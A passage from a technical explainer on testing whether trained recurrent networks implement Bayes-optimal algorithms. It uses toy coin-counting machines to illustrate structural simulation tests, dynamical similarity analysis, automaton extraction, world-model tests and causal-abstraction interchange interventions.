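|---|---|---|
| Averaging machine | 0 | 0.6 (correct) |
| Transcript machine | 2/9 per entry | 0.6 (correct) |
| Unread-count machine | 2/9 for each transcript entry, 0 for the register | 0.6 (correct) |

The unread-count machine's average error over its four entries is 1/6, lower than the transcript machine's. By this measure it is closer to the counting machine, but only because of a register it never reads.

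These errors are for the full states. Keeping only the leading principal components can hide the transcript machine's failure completely. After exactly three flips, only h varies in the counting machine, so the procedure would keep one component of the transcript. Under the uniform prior, flips of the same coin tend to agree, so transcripts vary most along the sum of their entries. This sum is the head count, and the state dissimilarity would therefore be 0 both ways. The discarded components, which record the order of the flips, make up 4/9 of the variance. In the trained networks, at most 12% of the variance could be hidden this way, though the network's readout might still depend on that part.

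### Trained networks and ideal agents

Mikulik and colleagues applied the method to 14 tasks with episodes of 20 steps. Ten were prediction tasks, with observations from coins, three-outcome variables, or Gaussian or exponential distributions. Four were two-armed bandits with binary or Gaussian rewards. For each task, the researchers trained 10 networks from different random starting weights.

In the bandit tasks, the ideal agent updates its beliefs and also calculates a Gittins index for each lever. This score combines the lever's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it. The agent pulls the lever with the higher index.

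Trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. In the bandits, the difference in expected reward was between 0.083 and 0.415 before training and between 0.002 and 0.010 after. The structural results are more mixed. The next table gives medians over the 10 networks for five of the tasks, written as before training → after training.

| Task | Network to reference: Dₛ | Network to reference: Dₒ | Reference to network: Dₛ | Reference to network: Dₒ |
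|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, prior favouring tails | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Gaussian, prior mean 1 | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Bandit, binary rewards, uniform priors | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
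| Bandit, Gaussian rewards, wide prior | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

The trained networks did very well in the network-to-reference direction. For the uniform coin, the state dissimilarity was 0.031, so the map recovered about 97% of the variance in the ideal agent's state, and the resulting predictions were almost perfect. The clearest exception was one of the exponential tasks, where the output dissimilarity was still 0.842 after training.

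In the reference-to-network direction, the states again matched closely, with a dissimilarity of 0.040 or lower in all ten prediction tasks. The outputs matched much less well. For the uniform coin, the output dissimilarity was nearly 50 times as large as in the other direction. If the published values are averages per step, as they appear to be, an output dissimilarity of 0.030 is roughly the error of predicting 0.48 when the right answer is 0.6. The three-outcome tasks had lower output dissimilarities, from 0.010 to 0.024, and the Gaussian task in the table had a much higher one.

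The bandit results are worse still. With binary rewards and uniform priors, the trained network's average reward was 0.104 below the ideal agent's when its actions were chosen from the mapped states. An untrained network acting from its own states fell short by 0.109. In the two Gaussian bandits, the trained network fell short by 0.430 and 0.068, and the untrained network by 0.415 and 0.083. Using the mapped states therefore lost most or all of the benefit of training in three of the four bandits. The loss was small, at 0.008, only in the bandit whose priors favoured one lever.

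Mikulik and colleagues conclude that structural equivalence holds "to a large extent", with the ideal agents simulating the networks well but not always the reverse. That seems fair for the coin with a uniform prior and the three-outcome tasks, but it is hard to accept for the bandits, where simulation mostly failed in the direction that good behaviour doesn't guarantee. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS thought the paper played this failure down. The reviewer suspected that the networks had picked up spurious correlations in their inputs, and that the differences in representation might lead to different behaviour on new tasks.

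### Why the outputs fail when the states match

Mikulik and colleagues' explanation is that the networks' summaries are sufficient but not minimal. Like the transcript machine, a network may distinguish histories that the ideal agent merges. They point out that training doesn't explicitly reward a network for merging such histories.

This is plausible, but the measurements don't fit it neatly. The transcript machine, the pure case of a non-minimal summary, has wrong mapped states and right outputs, whereas the trained networks have nearly right mapped states and wrong outputs. Either the readout is very sensitive to small errors in the leading components, or the missing information is in the components that the procedure sets to their means.

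The second possibility would also affect networks whose summaries are minimal. A machine could store h, n and p, update all three correctly, and read its prediction from p. Since h and n determine p, this is the counting machine with its states renamed, and the two are computationally equivalent. But p is not a weighted sum of h and n, so the machine's states lie on a curved surface. Keeping two principal components and setting the third to its mean would flatten the surface, making the stored p and the prediction wrong for many states. A map that predicts the network's whole state would avoid this problem. Comparing its output errors with the published ones would show how much of the failure comes from discarding components.

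### The reservoir effect

Another oddity in the table's bandit rows is that the state dissimilarity in the network-to-reference direction was already low before training. Across the four bandits, it ranged from 0.028 to 0.119 in untrained networks and from 0.023 to 0.099 in trained ones, and in one bandit it was higher after training.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect. The name comes from reservoir computing, the technique of training only the readout of a random recurrent network, which Hennig and colleagues also used. A single unit is enough to show how such a network can preserve the past. Let its state start at 0 and follow the rule

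s ← s/2 + x

where x is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. After heads-tails-heads the state is 0.75, after tails-heads-heads it is 1.25, and after heads-heads-tails it is −0.25. With unlimited precision, every history leads to a different number, so some function recovers h and n exactly. The rule does nothing that resembles counting, and the function that recovers the counts has to be complicated. A large random network spreads its histories over hundreds of dimensions, which makes them easier for a mapping network to tell apart.

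A low state dissimilarity in the network-to-reference direction may therefore show only that the network still retains information about its inputs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, which extended the method to more tasks, reached the same conclusion from its own untrained networks.

Adding the output dissimilarity doesn't help much. In the untrained bandit networks, the network-to-reference output dissimilarities were 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085, while the differences in reward between these networks and the ideal agents were 0.109, 0.151, 0.415 and 0.083. The two are close because the map recovers the ideal agent's state well enough for the ideal readout to choose well, so the output dissimilarity mostly reflects the difference between those good choices and the network's own bad ones. In practice, the network-to-reference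 test amounts to a nonlinear probe plus a comparison of behaviour.

Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues was unsure whether the structural result came from the flexible mapping network, and asked for a comparison with agents that see only the last few observations. The published appendix reports the performance of such agents but not their dissimilarities. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the response to the reviews.

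The reservoir effect does not explain the low state dissimilarities in the other direction, which ranged from 0.051 to 0.181 in the untrained bandit networks. If each history has its own point in the network's memory, the counts should predict that point badly. For the single unit, the best guess of its state from h = 2, n = 3 is about 0.58, but the states range from −0.25 to 1.25.

The choice of inputs might be responsible. A fully trained network generated all the bandit histories, including those used to analyze untrained networks. Trained agents tend to settle on the better lever, and in such repetitive histories one can infer much of the order of events from the counts. Another reviewer asked how using the network's own play affects the validity of the results. Repeating the comparison on histories with randomly chosen levers would help answer that.

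### Implanted states and sampled histories

In the reference-to-network test, the researcher overwrites the network's state with one calculated from the ideal agent's state, then runs the network's own output layers on it. This limited form of intervention goes beyond comparing recordings, which explains how the test could find a failure that the state dissimilarities alone did not show.

Implanting a state is a limited test because the implanted state represents the history that the network has just processed. The correct output is the one the network would have given anyway, so the test only measures whether the replacement damages the output. Interchange interventions instead insert a state from a different input and check whether the output changes as the reference model predicts. The implant test also replaces the entire state at once, so it can't show which part of the network holds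 which quantity.

The researcher also implants a new mapped state at each step and records one output, instead of letting the network continue from the previous state, so errors can't accumulate. If the network had to keep running from an implanted state, it would carry any error into its next update.

The test checks transitions indirectly. If φ(uₜ) is close to vₜ at two consecutive steps of a shared history, the map has preserved the transition between them. But this covers only the histories in the sample. A coin can produce about two million histories of up to 20 flips, and 500 test episodes contain at most 10,000 of them. In bandits, a sample of good play will rarely include a long run of pulls on the worse lever. Mikulik and colleagues name coverage as the main difficulty in applying the method to more complex agents.

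Another limit is that the reference model must be computable. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues expressed doubt that results on analytically solvable tasks carry over to problems of real significance. But the method doesn't require either machine to be optimal, so researchers could also use it to compare two trained agents. This would show whether the agents share a computation, but not what that computation is.

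Even a perfect result in both directions would not show how a machine computes each update. The counting machine finds its next state by addition. Another machine could store the same two numbers and look up the next state in a table with an entry for every combination of h, n and new flip. For episodes of 20 flips, the table needs 420 entries. Over those 20 flips, the two machines have identical states, transitions and outputs, so each simulates the other exactly. At the twenty-first flip, the counting machine keeps adding, but the table has no entry for the next state.

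## Other structural tests: comparing dynamics and extracting automata

A simulation test depends on a fitted map between a network's states and the reference model's variables, and a bad map can be mistaken for a real difference between the network and the model. Other tests don't need such a map. They compare how the two systems' states evolve, reduce the network to a finite list of states and transitions, or check which histories the network responds to in the same way.

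### States that stay put

To remember something, a recurrent network needs states that persist when no new information arrives. In fixed-point analysis, the researcher holds the input at a constant value x₀, often zero, and searches numerically for hidden states h₀ that the update rule F leaves almost unchanged:

F(h₀, x₀) ≈ h₀

States that drift very slowly also count. Near each fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network:

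hₜ ≈ h₀ + J(hₜ₋₁ − h₀)

The matrix J contains the derivative of each unit's new value with respect to each unit's old value, and its eigenvalues describe how a small displacement changes. The displacement shrinks in directions where the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1 and grows where it is greater. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves the displacement, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state oscillate.

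Suppose that on some steps nobody flips the coin. The counting machine does not change h or n on those steps, so all its states are fixed points and both eigenvalues are 1. When x is 0, the single random unit from the reservoir example, s ← s/2 + x, has only one fixed point, at s = 0, with an eigenvalue of 1/2. After three idle steps, it retains an eighth of its earlier value. Fixed points can also reveal surplus memory, since the transcript machine has a separate fixed point for every sequence of flips.

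### Shape and structure in thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared fixed points with geometry in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, using four kinds of recurrent network and varying the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input), size, regularisation and random seed. They compared geometry mainly with SVCCA, which keeps the directions in which each network's activity varies most and then finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between networks.

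In the flip-flop task, pulses of +1 or −1 occasionally arrive on three channels, and the network must continuously output the value of the last pulse on each. The obvious reference model has eight states, one for each combination of the three signs. A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, and unstable ones between them that sent activity towards a corner. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned this structure into a graph by starting the network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it went. The graphs were very similar across all architectures, whereas SVCCA, like CKA, separated the networks by architecture and activation function.

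Results on the other tasks were less uniform. Networks that had to produce a sine wave at a commanded frequency had one fixed point per command, and its complex eigenvalues nearly matched that frequency. Networks that had to add up one of two noisy signals had fixed points along an approximate line, which could hold the running total. On this task, the fixed-point structure differed by activation function. The simplest architecture also stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated architectures, such as the LSTM, spread it over many.

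The two measures can disagree because they depend on different properties. SVCCA depends on the shape of the set of states, which the activation function influences whatever the task. For example, tanh confines each unit to values between −1 and 1, while ReLU has no upper limit. The fixed-point graph records only which states persist and where the others lead. SVCCA similarity is poor evidence of shared computation, because in one comparison on the adding task it placed trained ReLU networks closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks.

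The agreement between the flip-flop graphs is somewhat overstated because Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were less than 10% of the total. The fixed points also describe the network only under constant input, whereas a learner revises its beliefs when new observations arrive. Two networks with the same fixed points could still process an observation differently.

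### Fitting linear dynamics to recordings

Finding fixed points requires running the network from states of the researcher's choosing, which is rarely possible with a brain. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings. It has three steps:

1. At each time, join the current state and a number of earlier states into one long vector. With enough of this history, called a delay embedding, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
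2. Reduce the long vectors to r coordinates, v, and fit the matrix A that best predicts the next step: vₜ₊₁ ≈ Avₜ.
3. Repeat this for the other system, then find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices most alike.

The distance is what remains after the best alignment:

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The rotation is necessary because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 240 networks trained on the flip-flop task. A classifier using geometric distances identified a network's architecture and activation function with high accuracy, but its accuracy was close to chance with DSA distances. Most DSA distances were near zero, which agrees with the fixed-point results.

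They also tested the opposite case, with three noisy systems: one with a single stable state, one with two, and one with a line of them. They adjusted the inputs so that the systems' average trajectories were indistinguishable. They report that DSA could still tell the systems apart, but comparisons of shape could not. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* similarly reports that four factors that affect DSA distances between trained networks do not constrain the networks' geometry in the same way.

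But a DSA distance is hard to interpret as a verdict on whether two systems follow the same rule. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, start from the exact criterion, which is called conjugacy. If f and g are the update rules of two systems without inputs, the systems are conjugate when some one-to-one map h between their states satisfies

h(f(s)) = g(h(s))

This is the transition condition for simulation, except that the map must also be invertible. A rotation that aligns two fitted matrices may not correspond to any such map, and some valid maps don't correspond to a rotation.

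To show this, Godara and colleagues took a system whose state is a number that moves steadily towards 1/2, and relabelled its states with increasingly wavy one-to-one functions. Each relabelled system is conjugate to the original by construction, yet the DSA distance, after scaling, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. The distance from their own method, which searches only over relabellings of states, stayed below about 0.08, but they had given the method a family of functions to search that included the right one.

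The reverse error is also possible. For example, one system might slide along an endless sequence made from two symbols, and another along one made from three. The exact linear descriptions of these systems are rotations of each other. But 2ⁿ of the two-symbol sequences repeat every n steps, compared with 3ⁿ of the three-symbol sequences, so no one-to-one map can match the two systems step by step.

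These toy examples don't refute the flip-flop results, where fixed points support the same conclusion, but they show that neither a small nor a large distance is decisive by itself. The fit also depends on settings, and *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the length of the delay can be difficult to tune in practice.

### Inputs and readouts

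DSA has another weakness that matters more for belief states. It ignores inputs, although a reference model such as the counting machine changes state only in response to them. Two copies of the same bandit agent could look different merely because they had tried different levers. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, therefore add the input u to the fitted rule:

vₜ₊₁ ≈ Avₜ + Buₜ

The next step is to compare the matrices A and B of the two systems under a shared rotation. The counting machine fits this linear form exactly, since its A leaves h and n unchanged and its B adds x to h and 1 to n. The averaging machine's correction, (x−p)/(n+3), is not linear in its state, so a simple linear fit could make the two machines look different even though each simulates the other.

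In simulations, Huang and colleagues combined two sets of internal dynamics with two ways of receiving input, and observed only 2 of each system's 20 dimensions. They scored how well the distances grouped systems with the same internal dynamics. Their method scored 0.94 out of a possible 1, and a version that ignored inputs scored 0.6.

They also studied recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, and reported that high-performing networks had similar dynamics while low-performing ones varied more. This would be expected if a task strongly favours one computation, but it doesn't show which computation that is. To identify it, a researcher could include the ideal agent among the systems compared. For agents, a natural choice of u combines the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward, as in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*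 (2026).

Two learners with identical dynamics can still read out different predictions from their states. For example, a learner might start out fairly confident that the coin is close to fair, as if it had already seen four heads and four tails beyond what the uniform prior assumes. It keeps and updates the same counts as the counting machine, but predicts heads with probability (h+5)/(n+10). After heads, tails, heads, this gives about 0.54 instead of 0.6. Fixed-point analysis and DSA would both find the two learners identical, so a researcher has to compare their outputs separately.

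### Extracting a finite machine

Another approach is to replace the network with a finite automaton, a state machine whose states and transitions fit in a table that a person can read.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), by Koul and colleagues, does this for trained agents by inserting discrete elements into the network. These restrict its memory and observations to a limited set of codes, while the rest of the network still uses continuous values. Running the agent then produces a list of memory codes and the transitions between them. The list is often long, so researchers usually minimise it by merging memory codes that produce the same outputs for every later sequence of inputs.

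Minimising makes the machine easier to read, but it can remove the evidence a structural test relies on. Over 20 flips, a transcript machine can reach 2,097,151 states. Minimising it leaves 231, one for each possible pair of h and n, and the result is exactly the counting machine. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) raise a related complaint in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that minimising merges states with different meanings. In case studies on seven Atari games and three control tasks, they start from the full machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the agent's key decision points.

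*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies Dana Angluin's L-star algorithm to a network that accepts or rejects sequences. L-star learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question, and here the network is the teacher.

The algorithm can query whether the teacher accepts a particular sequence, and running the network on that sequence gives the answer. Suppose the network accepts exactly the sequences of coin flips with an even number of heads. It accepts the empty sequence, rejects a single head, and accepts both a single tail and two heads. From results like these, L-star constructs a candidate two-state automaton that switches state at every head.

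The algorithm can also check whether its proposed automaton is correct and get a counterexample if it isn't. This is harder, because nobody can try every sequence. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's continuous state space into a finite number of regions and compare the resulting approximate automaton with the proposed one. When the two disagree, running the network shows whether the proposed automaton is wrong or the regions are too coarse.

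They report that the method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors. But L-star always searches for the smallest automaton with the right behaviour, so if the task had finitely many states, it would return the counting machine even for a transcript machine. An extracted automaton is therefore good evidence of which rule a network follows, but weaker evidence of how the network stores the information it needs.

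Regions or codes that are too coarse merge states that the network treats differently, while ones that are too fine split one meaningful state into many. When researchers collect transitions by running an agent, they can also miss some, as in simulation tests.

### Histories that should be treated alike

The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives a way to test a network's states without extracting them. It groups two histories together if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. If there are finitely many groups, the smallest automaton for the task has one state for each. A network that tracks the state correctly should therefore allow the same continuations after two histories if and only if they reach the same state of that automaton.

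*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test that needs only a network's output probabilities. Its motivating example is a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that doesn't track the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Its failure to track the board shows only in continuations long enough to fill a column.

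Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The reference model is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and its state is the current intersection together with the destination. They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. They then calculated three scores:

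- Compression precision takes two histories that reach the same state, samples 30 continuations that the network allows after one of them, and checks that it also allows them after the other. A single exception counts as a failure.
- Distinction recall takes two histories that reach different states and lists the shortest continuations that are valid after only the first. The score is the share of these that the network also allows after only the first.
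- Distinction precision is the share of the network's own distinctions between the two histories that are correct.

The network "allows" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The table also shows results from two more familiar tests, which measure how often the network's top prediction is valid and how accurately a linear probe identifies the current intersection.

| Training data | Valid next turn | Probe for intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
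|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks do very well on the familiar tests, but none treats histories as the map requires. The network trained on random walks tells different states apart almost perfectly, but for half of the states it fails to treat the histories that lead there alike. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, so these errors appear only further along the route.

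They then replaced some of each network's turns with the valid turn it rated least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk network's routes were all still valid at 10%, and about half were valid at 75%. The networks rank in the same order here as in their test scores, which suggests that the test measures something of practical importance.

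Results on other tasks were similarly mixed. For the board game Othello, a network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models, none more recent than early 2024, puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score among the eight was 0.53.

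The low scores need careful interpretation because the 1% threshold counts a turn as a failure if its probability is 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, even though the network treats the two histories almost identically. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and other rules for what the network allows. Conversely, the transcript machine would pass a version of the test for the coin, because the test uses only outputs.

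The training data can also make the street map or the rules of Othello the wrong reference model. A perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would score badly on distinction recall. A perfect predictor of championship Othello might need more than the board, since earlier moves could reveal how well someone plays and so help predict the next move. It would then make different predictions after two openings that reach the same board. The compression score of 0.00 shows that the network doesn't treat the board as the whole state, but a perfect predictor might not either.

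## The case for intervening on the network

A probe can read the head count from the unread-count machine's register without error, yet the register has no effect on the machine's predictions. People who favour interventions therefore set a causal standard, under which a network implements an algorithm only if changing the part of the network that matches one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm.

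Neural networks suit this standard unusually well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers can measure and change a network's activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

### What causal abstraction requires

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. The coin machines are causal models, and so is a neural network, whose variables are its activations. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, overriding their rules, and leaves the other rules in place.

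To compare a network N with a reference model A, the researcher first proposes which part of N holds each variable of A. The alignment map τ translates the activations in each part into a value of the matching variable. Let N[i] be the network under an intervention i, and A[τ(i)] the reference model under the matching intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call A a causal abstraction of N when, for every input x and every intervention i with a counterpart in A,

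τ(N[i](x)) = A[τ(i)](τ(x))

On the left side, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the change, then run the reference model. The transition condition for simulation has the same form, but with an ordinary update in place of the intervention.

Most values that a researcher could write into a network have no obvious translation. The usual solution is to borrow values from other inputs, in what researchers call an interchange intervention or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations in some part Y. The next run uses a base input, but with Y forced to the recorded values. If Y is supposed to hold the variable Z, the researcher makes the same swap in the reference model and compares the two outputs:

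N[Y ← Y(source)](base) and A[Z ← Z(source)](base)

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The reference model adds the first two, then adds the third to the result. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's first sum, 3, with the source's, 9, makes the reference model output 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when it processes 1, 2, 3 with the source's activations in the part that supposedly holds the first sum.

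Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. For m inputs,

IIA = (1/m²) Σ 1[τ(N[Y ← Y(source)](base)) = A[Z ← Z(source)](base)]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs, and the term 1[…] is 1 when the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually estimate the score from a sample of pairs. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures how often the network's output matches the reference model's.

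### Swapping the head count

Suppose the base input is heads, tails, heads, and the source input is three tails. Replacing the counting machine's h with its value from the source changes h from 2 to 0, so the prediction must fall from 3/5 to 1/5. The averaging machine's p is 3/5 on the base and 1/5 on the source, so copying p from the source gives the right prediction. If another head follows, both machines predict 1/3.

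Swapping the unread-count machine's register leaves its prediction at 3/5. But a single pair is a weak test. Across all 64 ordered pairs of three-flip sequences, the register swap gives the correct output in 20, for an IIA of 31%. In those 20 pairs, the base and source have the same number of heads, so the swap should not change the output. The swap fails in all 44 other pairs. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline, and counting only swaps that should change the output is often more informative.

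The averaging machine can fail the test when the source and base sequences differ in length. Suppose the source is a single head, so its h is 1 and its p is 2/3. Swapping h into the base gives the counting machine h = 1, n = 3 and a prediction of 2/5, but copying p gives the averaging machine a prediction of 2/3. The predictions differ because p alone does not determine h. For example, p is 1/2 both before any flip and after one head and one tail. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that the abstraction relation fails for an alignment if the same activations would need two different translations.

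The averaging machine can pass the test if the swap is done in one of two other ways. The researcher can swap p and n together, treating (h, n) as one variable. Or the researcher can translate the base's p into h, swap h, and translate back using the base's n, which gives p = 2/5 as required. The second method needs a nonlinear translation, because converting p into h involves multiplying p by n+2.

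### A first large test, on language inference

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied these ideas to language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The reference model was the procedure that had generated the correct labels. It works up a tree, determining the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between the phrases that contain them, and finally between the whole sentences.

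The researchers trained two networks on 500,000 examples, using a train-test split that makes generalisation especially hard. BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, answered 88.5% of the test examples correctly. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, got only 46.3% right, although it scored over 99% on its training examples. BERT might have succeeded because it had learned something like the tree.

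The researchers tested 14 intermediate variables of the tree one at a time, including the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. For each variable, they chose a set of candidate locations, each consisting of a layer and a word position. At each location, they swapped activations between 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, using all one million ordered pairs.

They did not expect every swap to work. They reported the largest group of examples within which all swaps worked in both directions, rather than an average, and required at least one of those swaps to change the correct answer. Within such a group, the reference model is a causal abstraction of the network. BERT had substantial groups for almost all the variables, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The best location for the object-phrase relation was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in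 the premise's object phrase. Swaps for this relation worked at only a few locations, although probes could read the relation at nearly all locations.

This is good evidence that BERT used some of the tree's intermediate results, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers identified each group from the results of the swaps, so we can't tell in advance whether a new sentence would belong to it. The training data also included labels for the matching phrases inside each sentence pair, so the networks were trained to compute the same relations that the researchers later looked for. Without these labels, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The labels can't fully explain the result, though, because the LSTM was trained on them too.

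### Searching for directions

In the language study, the researchers swapped the whole activation vector at a location. Swapping only part of a vector may require different coordinates. In the transcript machine, for example, no single memory slot holds the head count. Copying only the first slot from three tails into heads-tails-heads changes the state to (0, 0, 1), which gives a prediction of 2/5 instead of the 1/5 for three tails. Swapping all three slots works, but it replaces the order of the flips along with the head count.

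To change only the number of heads, the researcher can swap along the sum direction, in which all three slots rise or fall together. The slots of the base state (1, 0, 1) have a mean of 2/3, and the source's slots have a mean of 0. Subtracting 2/3 from each slot of the base gives

(1, 0, 1) − (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3)

The entries sum to 0, so the transcript machine correctly predicts 1/5. Each ingredient of the state comes from a real run, but no sequence of flips produces the state itself, since a slot normally contains only 0 or 1.

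Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to find such directions automatically. Earlier searches had tried groups of whole neurons one after another, which is slow and fails when a variable is spread across neurons that also do other work. The new method works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network, the number k of dimensions to swap, and a starting rotation R. This is a matrix that turns the coordinate axes without stretching anything.
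2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the network, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Make the matching swap in the reference model. Its output is the answer that the network should now give.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives this answer a higher probability, and repeat with other pairs. The network's weights stay the same throughout.
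7. Freeze R and measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

If z₁ and z₂ are the activation vectors for the base and the source, steps 2 to 4 replace z₁ with

z′ = Rᵀ((I − P)Rz₁ + PRz₂)

where I is the identity matrix, P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to 0, and the transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation. The search minimises −Σ log q(y), where y is the reference model's output after the swap and q(y) is the probability that the network gives it. For the transcript machine, the sum direction corresponds to a rotation whose first row is (1, 1, 1)/√3, with k = 1.

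The researchers illustrate this with a small network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden units together hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer from false to true. Copying the first hidden unit from the source gives an output of −0.26, which counts as false. Undoing the rotation before making the same swap gives 0.08, which counts as true. The network does implement the algorithm, but in rotated coordinates rather than in individual neurons.

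The next table gives the results for the coin machines on all 64 pairs of three-flip sequences. It includes a version of the transcript machine that rounds each slot to 0 or 1 before adding, which doesn't change its predictions for real coin flips.

| Machine and part swapped | Prediction for the base heads-tails-heads and the source three tails | Correct out of 64 pairs | Correct out of the 44 pairs where the prediction should change |
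|---|---|---|---|
| Counting machine, h | 1/5 | 64 | 44 |
| Averaging machine, p | 1/5 | 64 | 44 |
| Transcript machine, sum direction | 1/5 | 64 | 44 |
| Rounding transcript machine, sum direction | 1/5 | 28 | 8 |
| Rounding transcript machine, all slots | 1/5 | 64 | 44 |
| Unread-count machine, register | 3/5 | 20 | 0 |
| Unread-count machine, sum direction of the transcript | 1/5 | 64 | 44 |

The rounding machine passes on the first pair only because (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) happens to round to three tails. If the source is three heads, the swap gives (4/3, 1/3, 4/3), which rounds back to heads, tails, heads. The prediction therefore stays at 3/5 when it should rise to 4/5. The same machine passes perfectly when the researcher swaps all the slots. A low IIA is therefore evidence against one proposed location for a variable, but the network might still contain the variable somewhere else or in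 another form.

### Results in small networks

Geiger and colleagues first ran the search on small three-layer networks that they had trained on the equality task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The networks solved the task perfectly. The reference model was the stepwise algorithm, which compares the objects in each pair first. The table shows the best IIA in each layer for three choices of variables to swap. Guessing would score about 0.5.

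| Variables swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first layer's activations behave as the stepwise algorithm predicts. The scores fall in later layers, probably because the network has begun to combine the two comparisons into its answer. An exhaustive search over swaps of whole neurons found a best score of 0.60 for the two comparisons in the first layer. A researcher relying on that search would have rejected an algorithm that the network follows.

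The second task was a simpler kind of language inference in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one word. A man talking in a taxi is a man talking in a car, so the premise entails the hypothesis. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The reference model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth layer of a BERT network, the search found 256 dimensions for each variable, with an IIA of 1.00. The closest match that used whole neurons had an IIA of 0.51.

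These scores come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs of the search, a weakness that step 7 avoids. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the equality result, since a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters. A rotation of BERT's 768-dimensional activation vector has 294,528, so results on unseen pairs would matter more for BERT.

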